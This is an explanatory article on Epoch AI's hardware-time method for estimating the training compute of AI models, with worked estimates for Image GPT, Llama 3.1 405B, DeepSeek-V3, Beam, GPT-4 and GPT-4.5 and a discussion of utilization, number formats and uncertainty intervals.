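# Epoch AI's hardware-time method for estimating the training compute of AI models

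## The formula and a first estimate: Image GPT

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. By the usual convention, training compute covers only the training run that produced the released model, not the experiments before it. For the largest models, it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

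Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains public databases of AI models and chips, estimates how much compute other companies use to train their models. One of its two main methods multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, the top speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the run probably achieved. Epoch called this hardware-time method "GPU time" in 2022, after the graphics processing units that do much of the world's AI training, and now lists it under "hardware details and usage".

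OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as *AI and Compute*, named algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of AI progress and observed that only compute is easy to quantify. Regulators have since attached legal duties to training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for a model to count as general-purpose, and they let developers estimate compute from either hardware or architecture, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

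Developers can do this easily, since anyone who spends that much on chips keeps careful accounts, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They add that developers rarely report the result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stricter criteria and a different set of companies probably explain part of that fall, but some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, gave a training compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025. Outsiders who want to compare models therefore have to estimate training compute from whatever the developer has revealed.

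### The two formulas

The hardware-time method is one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the achieved speed divided by the peak speed, a number between 0 and 1.

Epoch's other main method ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the model's mathematics requires. In the forward pass, a model turns an input into a prediction. Each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that training sets) multiplies one value, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter for every token, a token being one unit of input such as a fragment of a word. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. At each layer it computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each of these calculations costs about as much as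 the forward pass. The backward pass thus adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This shortcut holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so the parameter count should include only the active part. Epoch prefers to count operations when the details are available, because utilization is usually a guess.

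Both formulas appear in the appendix to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez counted operations for most models and used GPU time for the rest. They demonstrated the GPU-time method on AlexNet, an image classifier whose paper reported five to six days of training on two GTX 580 GPUs. Two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, running for 5.5 days at an assumed utilization of 0.33, would perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is within 10% of the direct count. But OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of 2 to 3, and warned that the GPU-time figure could easily be off by a factor of 2.

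In 2022, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho turned the appendix into a step-by-step procedure in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation of its model database, gives almost the same steps.

### From chip-days to FLOP

The procedure begins with chip-time, the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran. Four GPUs running for five days make 20 GPU-days. Some papers give chip-time directly, and others give the number of chips and the training time. Where a developer gives neither, Epoch estimates the number of chips and the training time from public information or from typical training runs. Chip-time alone is a poor measure of compute because a GPU today does far more arithmetic in a day than a GPU did ten years ago.

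The next step is to identify the chip. If the developer has not named it, the institution and year often narrow the choice. Google, for instance, tends to use its own TPUs. If they don't narrow it enough, the 2022 article has a table of average peak speeds by year, based on the hardware in 35 publications. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the average rises from 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 2012 to 6.47 × 10¹³ in 2021. These averages are rough. The 32-bit figure jumps sevenfold between 2018 and 2019, and the 16-bit figure drops between 2020 and 2021, which reflects the small number of papers in the sample more than changes in the chips' capabilities.

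A chip has a different peak speed for each number format it supports. FP32 stores a number in 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Fewer bits mean less precision and usually more speed. Erben and colleagues estimate that switching from FP16 to FP8 makes a chip about twice as fast, and on some chips the gain from FP32 to FP16 is much larger. Papers often omit the format, so Epoch has rules for guessing it. For models from before 2019, it assumes FP32. For later models, it guesses FP16 or BF16 if a company paid for a large run, because the company has both the motive and the engineers to use the fastest suitable format. An academic group more likely accepted its software's default settings. When Sevilla and colleagues asked a couple of PhD students how they optimized their training runs, the students typically said they just started the run and waited.

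Once the chip and number format are known, the peak speed can be found in the manufacturer's datasheet. Epoch AI also keeps a dataset of more than 180 AI chips with performance figures from these sheets. NVIDIA's datasheet for its A100 chip marks some speeds with an asterisk, meaning that they assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips weights equal to zero. Epoch treats sparsity as irrelevant to training, so the estimate should use the dense figure, which does not assume it.

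The other trap is the datasheet speed for tensor cores, circuits in NVIDIA chips that specialize in multiplying blocks of low-precision numbers. A network reaches this very high speed only if its dimensions suit the circuits, for example by being multiples of 8. Sevilla and colleagues rarely expect such a fit, so they advise using the chip's normal FP16 speed or lowering the utilization.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

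The last factor, utilization, usually has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI assumed 0.33 for GPUs in 2018. The 2022 article recommends 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks, and Epoch's current documentation gives 0.3–0.5 as typical of large training runs.

Much of the loss comes from memory. NVIDIA's *V100 DataSheet* (2019), for a chip common in AI data centres at the time, lists a tensor-core peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second. At those rates, the chip can perform about 139 operations for every byte it reads from memory. An FP16 number occupies two bytes, so the chip has to use each number it reads nearly 280 times to reach its peak speed. Multiplying two large matrices allows that much reuse, but adding two lists of numbers leaves most of the chip's arithmetic circuits idle. The problem gets worse with each generation because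 processors have sped up faster than memory.

Training on many chips adds communication time, because the chips must keep exchanging results over links that are slower than their own memory. The V100's NVLink connection carries 300 gigabytes per second, a third of its memory bandwidth, and the ordinary PCIe connection carries 32. A model too big for one chip's memory constantly depends on these links, which is why Epoch assumes lower utilization for bigger models.

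Some work also doesn't divide evenly across a chip. If a chip can process 80 blocks of a calculation at once and a layer produces 81, the last block takes a second round in which most of the chip is idle. Other calculations have to happen in a fixed order, so part of the chip is idle until earlier steps finish. Sevilla and colleagues think a utilization above 0.75 is very unlikely even on a single GPU, which has no network delays.

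### Image GPT

Image GPT is a convenient first case because OpenAI published its chip-time. OpenAI built the model in 2020 by training the architecture of its language model GPT-2 on images, fed in as sequences of pixels. OpenAI's announcement, *Image GPT*, lists heavy compute use among the project's limitations. iGPT-L, a version with 1.4 billion parameters, "was trained for roughly 2500 V100-days", compared with about 70 for a rival model of similar performance.

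That one phrase supplies both the chip-time and the chip. It leaves out the number format. Epoch reasons that a large model from a company in 2020 probably used FP16. The V100 came in several versions, and the one with NVLink, the usual choice for data centres, has the tensor-core peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Epoch sets utilization at 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

2,500 days × 86,400 s/day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

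The table repeats the sum with one input changed at a time.

| Change from Epoch's estimate | Peak (10¹² FLOP/s) | Utilization | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 0.3 | 8.1 × 10²¹ |
| PCIe version of the V100 | 112 | 0.3 | 7.3 × 10²¹ |
| Higher utilization | 125 | 0.4 | 1.1 × 10²² |
| FP32 instead of FP16 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| Chip unknown, 2020 average for FP16 | 420 | 0.3 | 2.7 × 10²² |

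Picking the wrong version of the chip changes the estimate by about 10%, and a plausible error in utilization changes it by about a third. The choice of number format changes it by a factor of eight. If OpenAI had not named the chip, using the yearly average would have made the estimate more than three times too high.

Epoch's choice of peak also does not fit well with its own advice about tensor cores. The 2022 article uses the full tensor-core speed here and compensates with a utilization rate of 0.3, the bottom of its usual range of 0.3 to 0.4, which lowers the result by a quarter at most. The V100's normal FP16 speed is roughly a quarter of its tensor-core speed and would have given about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

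There is some reason to think the lower figure is closer to the truth. Chen, Radford and colleagues' paper on the model, *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, reports 1,362 million parameters and one million training steps on batches of 128 images, with 1,024 or 2,304 pixels per image depending on the resolution. If each pixel is a token, the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens gives 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at the lower resolution and 2.4 × 10²¹ at the higher. The approximation omits some of the operations that relate pixels to one another, but these would add only about a tenth to a quarter to the total.

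If the 2,500 V100-days went into one such run, the chips achieved 4% or 9% of their tensor-core peak, depending on the resolution, which would be remarkably poor for a company with OpenAI's engineers. The slower formats fit better. The low-resolution count implies 32% of the FP32 peak, and the high-resolution count about 36% of the normal FP16 speed, both close to what Epoch would assume. OpenAI has not said which resolution the 2,500 days refer to, and the figure may cover more than one run. But on these numbers, the 8.1 × 10²¹ in Epoch's documentation is probably several times too high, and the most likely cause is the peak speed used.

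## Checking against operation counts: Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Epoch AI recommends estimating a model's training compute from both hardware time and operation counts where possible, and comparing the results. It did so in 2022 for a few models whose developers had disclosed enough, and the two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This agreement is encouraging, but the sample was small and could only include well-documented models, where the hardware-time method is least needed. The gap is larger for Image GPT, where the same article's hardware-time estimate is three to seven times the operation count.

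Two language models from 2024 allow a closer check, because their developers published parameters, tokens and chip-hours.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The largest is a dense model, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The operation count is therefore:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

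Meta gives the same total. For the hardware side, Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 for the 405B model. The H100 has a BF16 peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. With a utilization of 0.4, the middle of Epoch's current range:

30.84 × 10⁶ h × 3,600 s/h × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware-time estimate is 16% above the operation count. The two would match at a utilization of 0.35, but Meta reports 0.38 to 0.43, depending on the stage of the run.

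Two omissions probably account for most of that gap. Meta says useful training took more than 90% of the elapsed time, so nearly a tenth of the chip-hours may have produced nothing. The factor of 6 also leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. The fuller formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds 12 × layers × layer width × sequence length for each token. With Llama's 126 layers, width of 16,384 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 8%. This raises the count to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the implied utilization to 0.37, which is about equal to a rate of 0.41 reduced by a tenth for lost time.

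The chip-time is easy to get wrong. Meta reports using up to 16,384 GPUs, and it counted interruptions over a 54-day sample of the run to study reliability. Multiplying 16,384 GPUs by 54 days gives 21 million GPU-hours and an estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20% too low, because the sample doesn't cover the whole run. At 16,384 GPUs, 30.84 million GPU-hours would take 78 days.

The model card also gives a total of 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three model sizes. Using that total for the 405B model alone gives 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 50% too high. The technology site Notebookcheck mistakenly reported that the 405B model took over 54 days and 39.3 million GPU-hours to train. These two figures are inconsistent, because 39.3 million GPU-hours in 54 days would take about 30,000 GPUs. The article also gives the wrong token count, 16.55 trillion, which comes from Meta's calculation of the ideal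 amount of data for a 402-billion-parameter model.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining (the main stage, in which the model learns to predict text) covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million hours on NVIDIA's H800. Later stages added only 124,000 hours. The count for pretraining is:

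6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

As Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the H800 has the same peak speeds as the H100 but less memory and interconnect bandwidth. Choosing which peak to use is difficult because DeepSeek trained in mixed precision, with some of the work in FP8 and some in higher-precision formats, and the H100's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak.

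| Peak used (10¹² FLOP/s) | Utilization that matches the count | Estimate at 0.4 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16: 989 | 0.35 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| FP8: 1,979 | 0.17 | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |

With the BF16 peak and the default utilization rate, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is as close to the operation count as it was for Llama. The FP8 peak gives an estimate more than twice the count, and even a utilization of 0.3 gives 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still too high. The usual rule of using the peak for the fastest format in use therefore gives the worse estimate here.

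In an NVIDIA benchmark that trained the Llama 3.1 405B architecture on 2,304 H100s, switching from BF16 to FP8 made training about 1.6 times as fast. Peak throughput doubled, so utilization fell from 54% to 43%. Faster arithmetic doesn't remove the time that chips spend waiting for data or working in other formats. Epoch's 2022 default utilization rates also predate large-scale FP8 training, so they fit a 16-bit peak better.

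Another option is to average the peaks. In the NVIDIA study *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) do this for a mixed-precision run, weighting each format by its share of the operations. If DeepSeek had done half of its operations in FP8 and half in BF16, the combined peak would be about 1,320 × 10¹² FLOP/s and the utilization would be 0.26. However, outsiders rarely know the split between formats.

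Comparing the methods can also expose an error in the operation count. Putting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times what the chips could have done at their full BF16 peak.

However, DeepSeek may not have measured its chip-hours separately. The company also says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 H800-hours, which comes to exactly 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek probably calculated the total from its training speed, in which case the figure leaves out any downtime.

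### MFU, HFU and a circular check

Developers who disclose utilization usually give model FLOP utilization (MFU), which counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also counts operations that the chips repeat to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and if they don't all fit in memory, the chips can discard them and recompute them later.

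Suppose a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s trains a model of 10 billion parameters at 5,000 tokens per second. Training requires 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so MFU is 30%. If the chip repeats the whole forward pass, it performs 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so HFU is 40%. An estimate meant to match an operation count should use MFU, because HFU would make it a third too high.

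No sensor on the chip measures MFU. Developers calculate it from the training speed, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) sets out:

MFU = tokens per second × required FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

The required FLOP per token is an operation count, often 6 × parameters. If an outsider multiplies the developer's MFU, which is calculated from this count, by the peak and the training time, the peak cancels and the result is tokens × required FLOP per token, the same as the operation-counting estimate. Agreement between the two estimates shows only that the developer's figures for speed, time and tokens are consistent. An independent check requires a rate from other training runs or from a different kind of measurement.

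This circularity is easy to miss, as the compute estimate for EngGPT2, an Italian mixture-of-experts model, shows. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, estimated the model's compute to see where it stood under the EU's AI Act. They multiplied 235,000 hours on A100 chips by the FP16 peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s and an observed MFU of 21%, which gave 5.5 × 10²² FLOP for pretraining. This looks like a hardware-time estimate, but the 21% was presumably calculated from an operation count. A direct count from the published 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens gives 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. Rounding and different rules about which operations to include could explain the difference.

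A mistake in the developer's operation count also makes the MFU wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found a mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54%, apparently one of the most efficient on NVIDIA's internal clusters. The training software had counted operations as if the experts worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed them to 512. Correcting the count lowered the MFU to 18%. Anyone estimating the training compute from the original MFU would have overestimated it threefold.

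The team found the error because it had a way to measure utilization that did not depend on the model's design. It multiplied the share of clock cycles in which a chip's tensor cores were busy by the ratio of the chip's clock speed to its maximum. On single matrix multiplications, where the number of operations is known exactly, the result was typically within 1 to 3 percentage points of the true utilization. Across 608 real training jobs, the correlation between this measurement and reported MFU was 0.53, and 0.78 after the team excluded 82 jobs affected by miscounts.

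This measurement is closer to HFU than to MFU, because the counters include every tensor-core operation, even repeated ones. It also requires access to the chips, so anyone outside the company can get an independent rate only from other runs.

### The evidence behind the default rates

Epoch based its 2022 default utilization rates on several kinds of evidence. A 2020 draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra assumed 10% for teams that don't optimize hard and 25% for large projects that do. Patterson and colleagues had reported 25% for GPT-3 and 39% for Google's GShard. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI thought that about 40% was achievable on A100s. Researchers from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft had reached 43% to 52%, and Google had reached 56.5% for its language model LaMDA.

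Some of these utilization figures are guesses, and others come from engineers who were trying to achieve high utilization. Given these figures, 0.3 is a cautious choice for language models. It would have slightly overestimated GPT-3's training compute and put LaMDA's at about half the actual amount.

Epoch also ran its own experiment, in which Hobbhahn trained 13 image classifiers on a single P100 GPU and found utilization between 0.3 and 0.75 for most of them. Counting the operations was harder than timing the runs, because the profiler, a program that records what a GPU does during training, missed some operations and counted others several times. In one network, it counted a single operation 16 times. Hobbhahn removed the duplicates but could not restore the missing operations.

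Two of the networks, MobileNet and EfficientNet, had utilization of about 0.04 or less. Hobbhahn suspected the profiler of miscounting a type of layer that both use. But their utilization was also low when he counted operations with a different tool, so they may really have used the GPU poorly. Results from small image classifiers on one GPU have little bearing on language models that run on thousands of connected chips.

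Epoch AI currently assumes utilization of 30–50%, which is only modestly higher than it advised in 2022, and has found only weak evidence that utilization is rising over time. If utilization is the only input it has to assume, Epoch AI rates the estimate "Confident", meaning within a factor of 3.

### Utilization in 2026

Several 2026 models fall well below that range. The clearest example is Beam, a mixture-of-experts model by the US company Reflection, because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides every input for both methods. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which makes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run took 21.9 days on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, for which Reflection uses a BF16 peak of 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At a utilization of 0.4:

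6,144 × 21.9 days × 86,400 s/day × 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 = 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That estimate is three times the operation count and just over the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded the threshold.

Reflection's own figures explain the gap. MFU was 21% when training ran smoothly and averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that contributed to the final model. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, typically losing about an hour each time, and Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Multiplying 0.18 by 0.77 gives an effective utilization of 0.14 and an estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 9% of the count. Even a correct MFU therefore gives too high an estimate if the chip-time includes long interruptions.

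*Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models whose pretraining took 5,682 H100-hours on only four GPUs. The reported total of 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP implies a utilization of 45%. With so few chips, communication between them takes little time.

The table compares these runs. The implied utilization is the operation count divided by the number of operations the chips would have performed at full speed over the reported chip-time.

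| Model | Chip-hours | Peak (10¹² FLOP/s) | Operation count (FLOP) | Implied utilization | Estimate at 0.4 ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 989 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, BF16 peak | 2.664 million | 989 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 peak | 2.664 million | 1,979 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 2.3 |
| EngGPT2 | 235,000 | 312 | 4.5 × 10²² | 17% | 2.3 |
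| Beam | 3.23 million | 2,250 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% | 3.1 |
| Neurograf, five models | 5,682 | 990 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 45% | 0.9 |

Mixture-of-experts models are probably harder to run efficiently, because tokens have to travel between chips that hold different experts. DeepSeek put much of its engineering effort into overlapping that communication with computation. But other models can have low rates too. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median MFU of 18.7% for further training of Qwen3-4B, a small dense model, on H100s. The 608 jobs in the NVIDIA study averaged 25%.

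This evidence doesn't rule out utilization of 30–50% at the largest AI companies, which have the most to gain from tuning their training runs and publish the least about them. For a mixture-of-experts model from a smaller developer, a default of 40% looks too high.

### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch, assumed lower utilization when they used the hardware-time formula in reverse. They were estimating how much of the research and development computing budgets of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went into the final training runs of released models. They divided training compute by peak speed and utilization to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. For pretraining on H800s, they assumed an MFU of 15–35%, below Epoch's usual range because of the chip's weaker memory and connections.

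A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16 takes about 1.1 million H800-hours at 25% utilization and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. It costs $3.7 million at 15% utilization and $1.6 million at 35%. Denain and Wu drew utilization and price at random 50,000 times to see how uncertainty in both affected their results. They estimated that final training runs accounted for 23% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12% of Z.ai's.

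One of their inputs appears to be wrong. They give the H800 a peak of 1,513 × 10¹² FLOP/s for FP8 training, but they also say that the H800's peaks equal the H100's, and NVIDIA lists the H100's FP8 peak as 1,979 × 10¹². If the higher figure is right, they overestimated the cost of FP8 training by about 30%. The effect on their conclusion is small because only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, used FP8.

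The study's assumptions about reinforcement learning matter more. In this later stage, the model produces answers and learns from how well they score. Producing text uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does. The main text gives an MFU of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, but the appendix on the simulation gives 1–10%. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are 10% and about 3%, so the same compute would cost about three times as much under the appendix's assumption.

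There is little evidence for choosing between the two ranges. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report MFU "well below 10%" for EngGPT2's later training stages, which favours the lower range, but those stages used only 4,000 GPU-hours. Beam's reinforcement learning was far larger. It ran for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs, more than twice the chip-time of its pretraining. Four or five GPUs generated text for every one that updated the model. If all the GPUs ran for the full four weeks, 1% utilization would mean 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of Beam's pretraining compute, and 20% would mean 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times its pretraining compute.

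## Models whose developers disclose little: GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Grok

Meta, DeepSeek and Reflection published their chip-hours. OpenAI has not published the number of chips or the training time for GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has mostly described the training compute of its Grok models as multiples of the compute used for earlier ones. To apply the formula, outsiders have to estimate chip-time from leaks, satellite images and executives' remarks, and the errors in these estimates multiply together.

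### GPT-4

In its 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from hardware and training time. Public knowledge of that hardware goes back to one report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Patel and Wong (2023) said they had gathered its information "from many sources", which they did not name. They kept the details for paying subscribers, but The Decoder reported in *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) that these soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin.

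The leaked figures were about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. The utilization rate, 32% to 36%, appears in a summary on a brokerage's news site, Longport's *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023), which blames the low rate on failures that forced restarts. Numbers can change as people copy them: the same summary's headline gives GPT-4 18 trillion parameters, ten times the figure in The Decoder. But the utilization range is plausible, and the middle of each range gives:

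25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 s/day × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The lowest combination gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the highest gives 2.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ corresponds to a utilization of 33%. Epoch evidently relies on the leaked chip-time, because *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) derives 57 million GPU-hours for GPT-4 from Epoch's dataset, which equals exactly 25,000 chips running for 95 days.

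The chip type is the least uncertain of these inputs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that NVIDIA released the H100 that September. The A100 was therefore the obvious choice.

The number of chips is less certain. A year after the leak, SemiAnalysis's own *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reported that GPT-4 was trained on about 20,000 A100s, a fifth fewer than in the leak, again for 90 to 100 days. It gave a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as in Longport's summary of the leak. With fewer chips, that total requires a utilization of about 42%. If the total stayed the same while the chip count changed, SemiAnalysis probably didn't calculate the total from the chip count.

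It may have come from an operation count. According to The Decoder, the leak described a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of them active at a time, and about 13 trillion training tokens. Two experts have 222 billion parameters, which gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that many tokens. Another 54 billion parameters shared by all tokens would raise the count to 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model's total size to 1.83 trillion parameters, which fits the reported 1.8 trillion. If SemiAnalysis did calculate the compute this way and then derived utilization from the result, the hardware-time estimate is circular, like the one for EngGPT2.

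Inflection, a competing AI developer, provided a partial check on this estimate when it said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as its predecessor, for which Inflection reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 would then have taken at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch's estimate. However, Inflection may have taken its figure for GPT-4 from the same leak. If the leak was genuine, Epoch's estimate is probably right within a factor of two, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from one report with anonymous sources.

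### GPT-4.5: combining uncertain inputs

There was no comparable leak for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its chip-time as part of a study of OpenAI's spending in 2024, without estimating FLOP, because it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate. It also assumed that training lasted 90 to 165 days, since the run probably began in May and ended in September. The upper figure is longer than those dates allow, as 1 May to 30 September is 153 days.

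At 40% of the BF16 peak, the lowest values for cluster size and run length give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the highest give 5.6 × 10²⁶. This range is too wide to be an 80% interval, even though Epoch's limits for each input are 10th and 90th percentiles. Epoch gives a 10% chance that the cluster had fewer than 40,000 chips and a 10% chance that the run took less than 90 days. If the two are independent, the chance of both is only 1%.

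Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation, avoids this problem. A computer draws a value for each input from its assumed distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the results are then the ends of a proper 80% interval. Cottier and colleagues combined their inputs this way, mostly using log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve.

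When every input is log-normal and independent, the answer doesn't even need a computer. The medians multiply, and the spreads combine as:

s = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)

Here s is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a quantity's 90th percentile to its median. For GPT-4.5, s is 0.46 for the cluster and 0.30 for the duration. Treating the utilization range of 30–50% as another 80% interval gives an s of 0.26. The combined s is 0.61, so the limits of the 80% interval are a factor of 1.8 above and below the median of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

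| Method | Utilization | Low (FLOP) | High (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the extremes | 0.4 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Sampling | 0.4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Multiplying the extremes | 0.3–0.5 | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Sampling | 0.3–0.5 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |

With three uncertain inputs, the extremes enclose about 97% of the samples instead of 80%, and each further input makes the overstatement worse.

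The result assumes that cluster size and training time are independent. A larger cluster would probably have finished sooner, which would narrow the interval. Errors shared between models widen the interval for totals. Denain and Wu therefore drew a single utilization rate and a single rental price in each round and applied them to every model in their sample. Separate draws would have let the errors cancel and made the total look more certain than it was. Sampling also cannot correct the estimate if a premise is wrong, for example if OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 somewhere other than Goodyear.

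### Benchmark imputation

Epoch AI's 2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the lowest hardware-time value and a quarter of the median. At the median chip-time of 185 million H100-hours, this figure would imply a utilization of only 10%. The list groups GPT-4.5 with models such as GPT-4o, whose compute Epoch inferred from test scores.

Epoch falls back on this benchmark imputation when a developer discloses too little for either main method. It collects scores on tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU and GPQA, for models with known training compute. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that would produce the target model's score, and takes the median across tests. Better training methods let models score higher with the same compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least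 as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

To measure the error, Epoch left out models with known compute and imputed their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen-2 was close, at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true 3.0 × 10²⁴, but the one for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6. Llama 3.1 405B used the most compute of any model in the published test, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the hardware-time estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-4.5 used about seven times as much.

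High scores are also a problem, because small differences between strong models can produce large differences in imputed compute. On a simple S-curve that runs from 0 to 100%, the logarithm of compute rises linearly with ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. An increase from 95% to 97% therefore raises the logarithm of the estimate more than six times as much as an increase from 50% to 52%.

Imputation is also likely to underestimate GPT-4.5's training compute. The method assumes that a model performs about as well for its compute as the reference models do, so its estimate for a large model with disappointing scores will be too low. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the release was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

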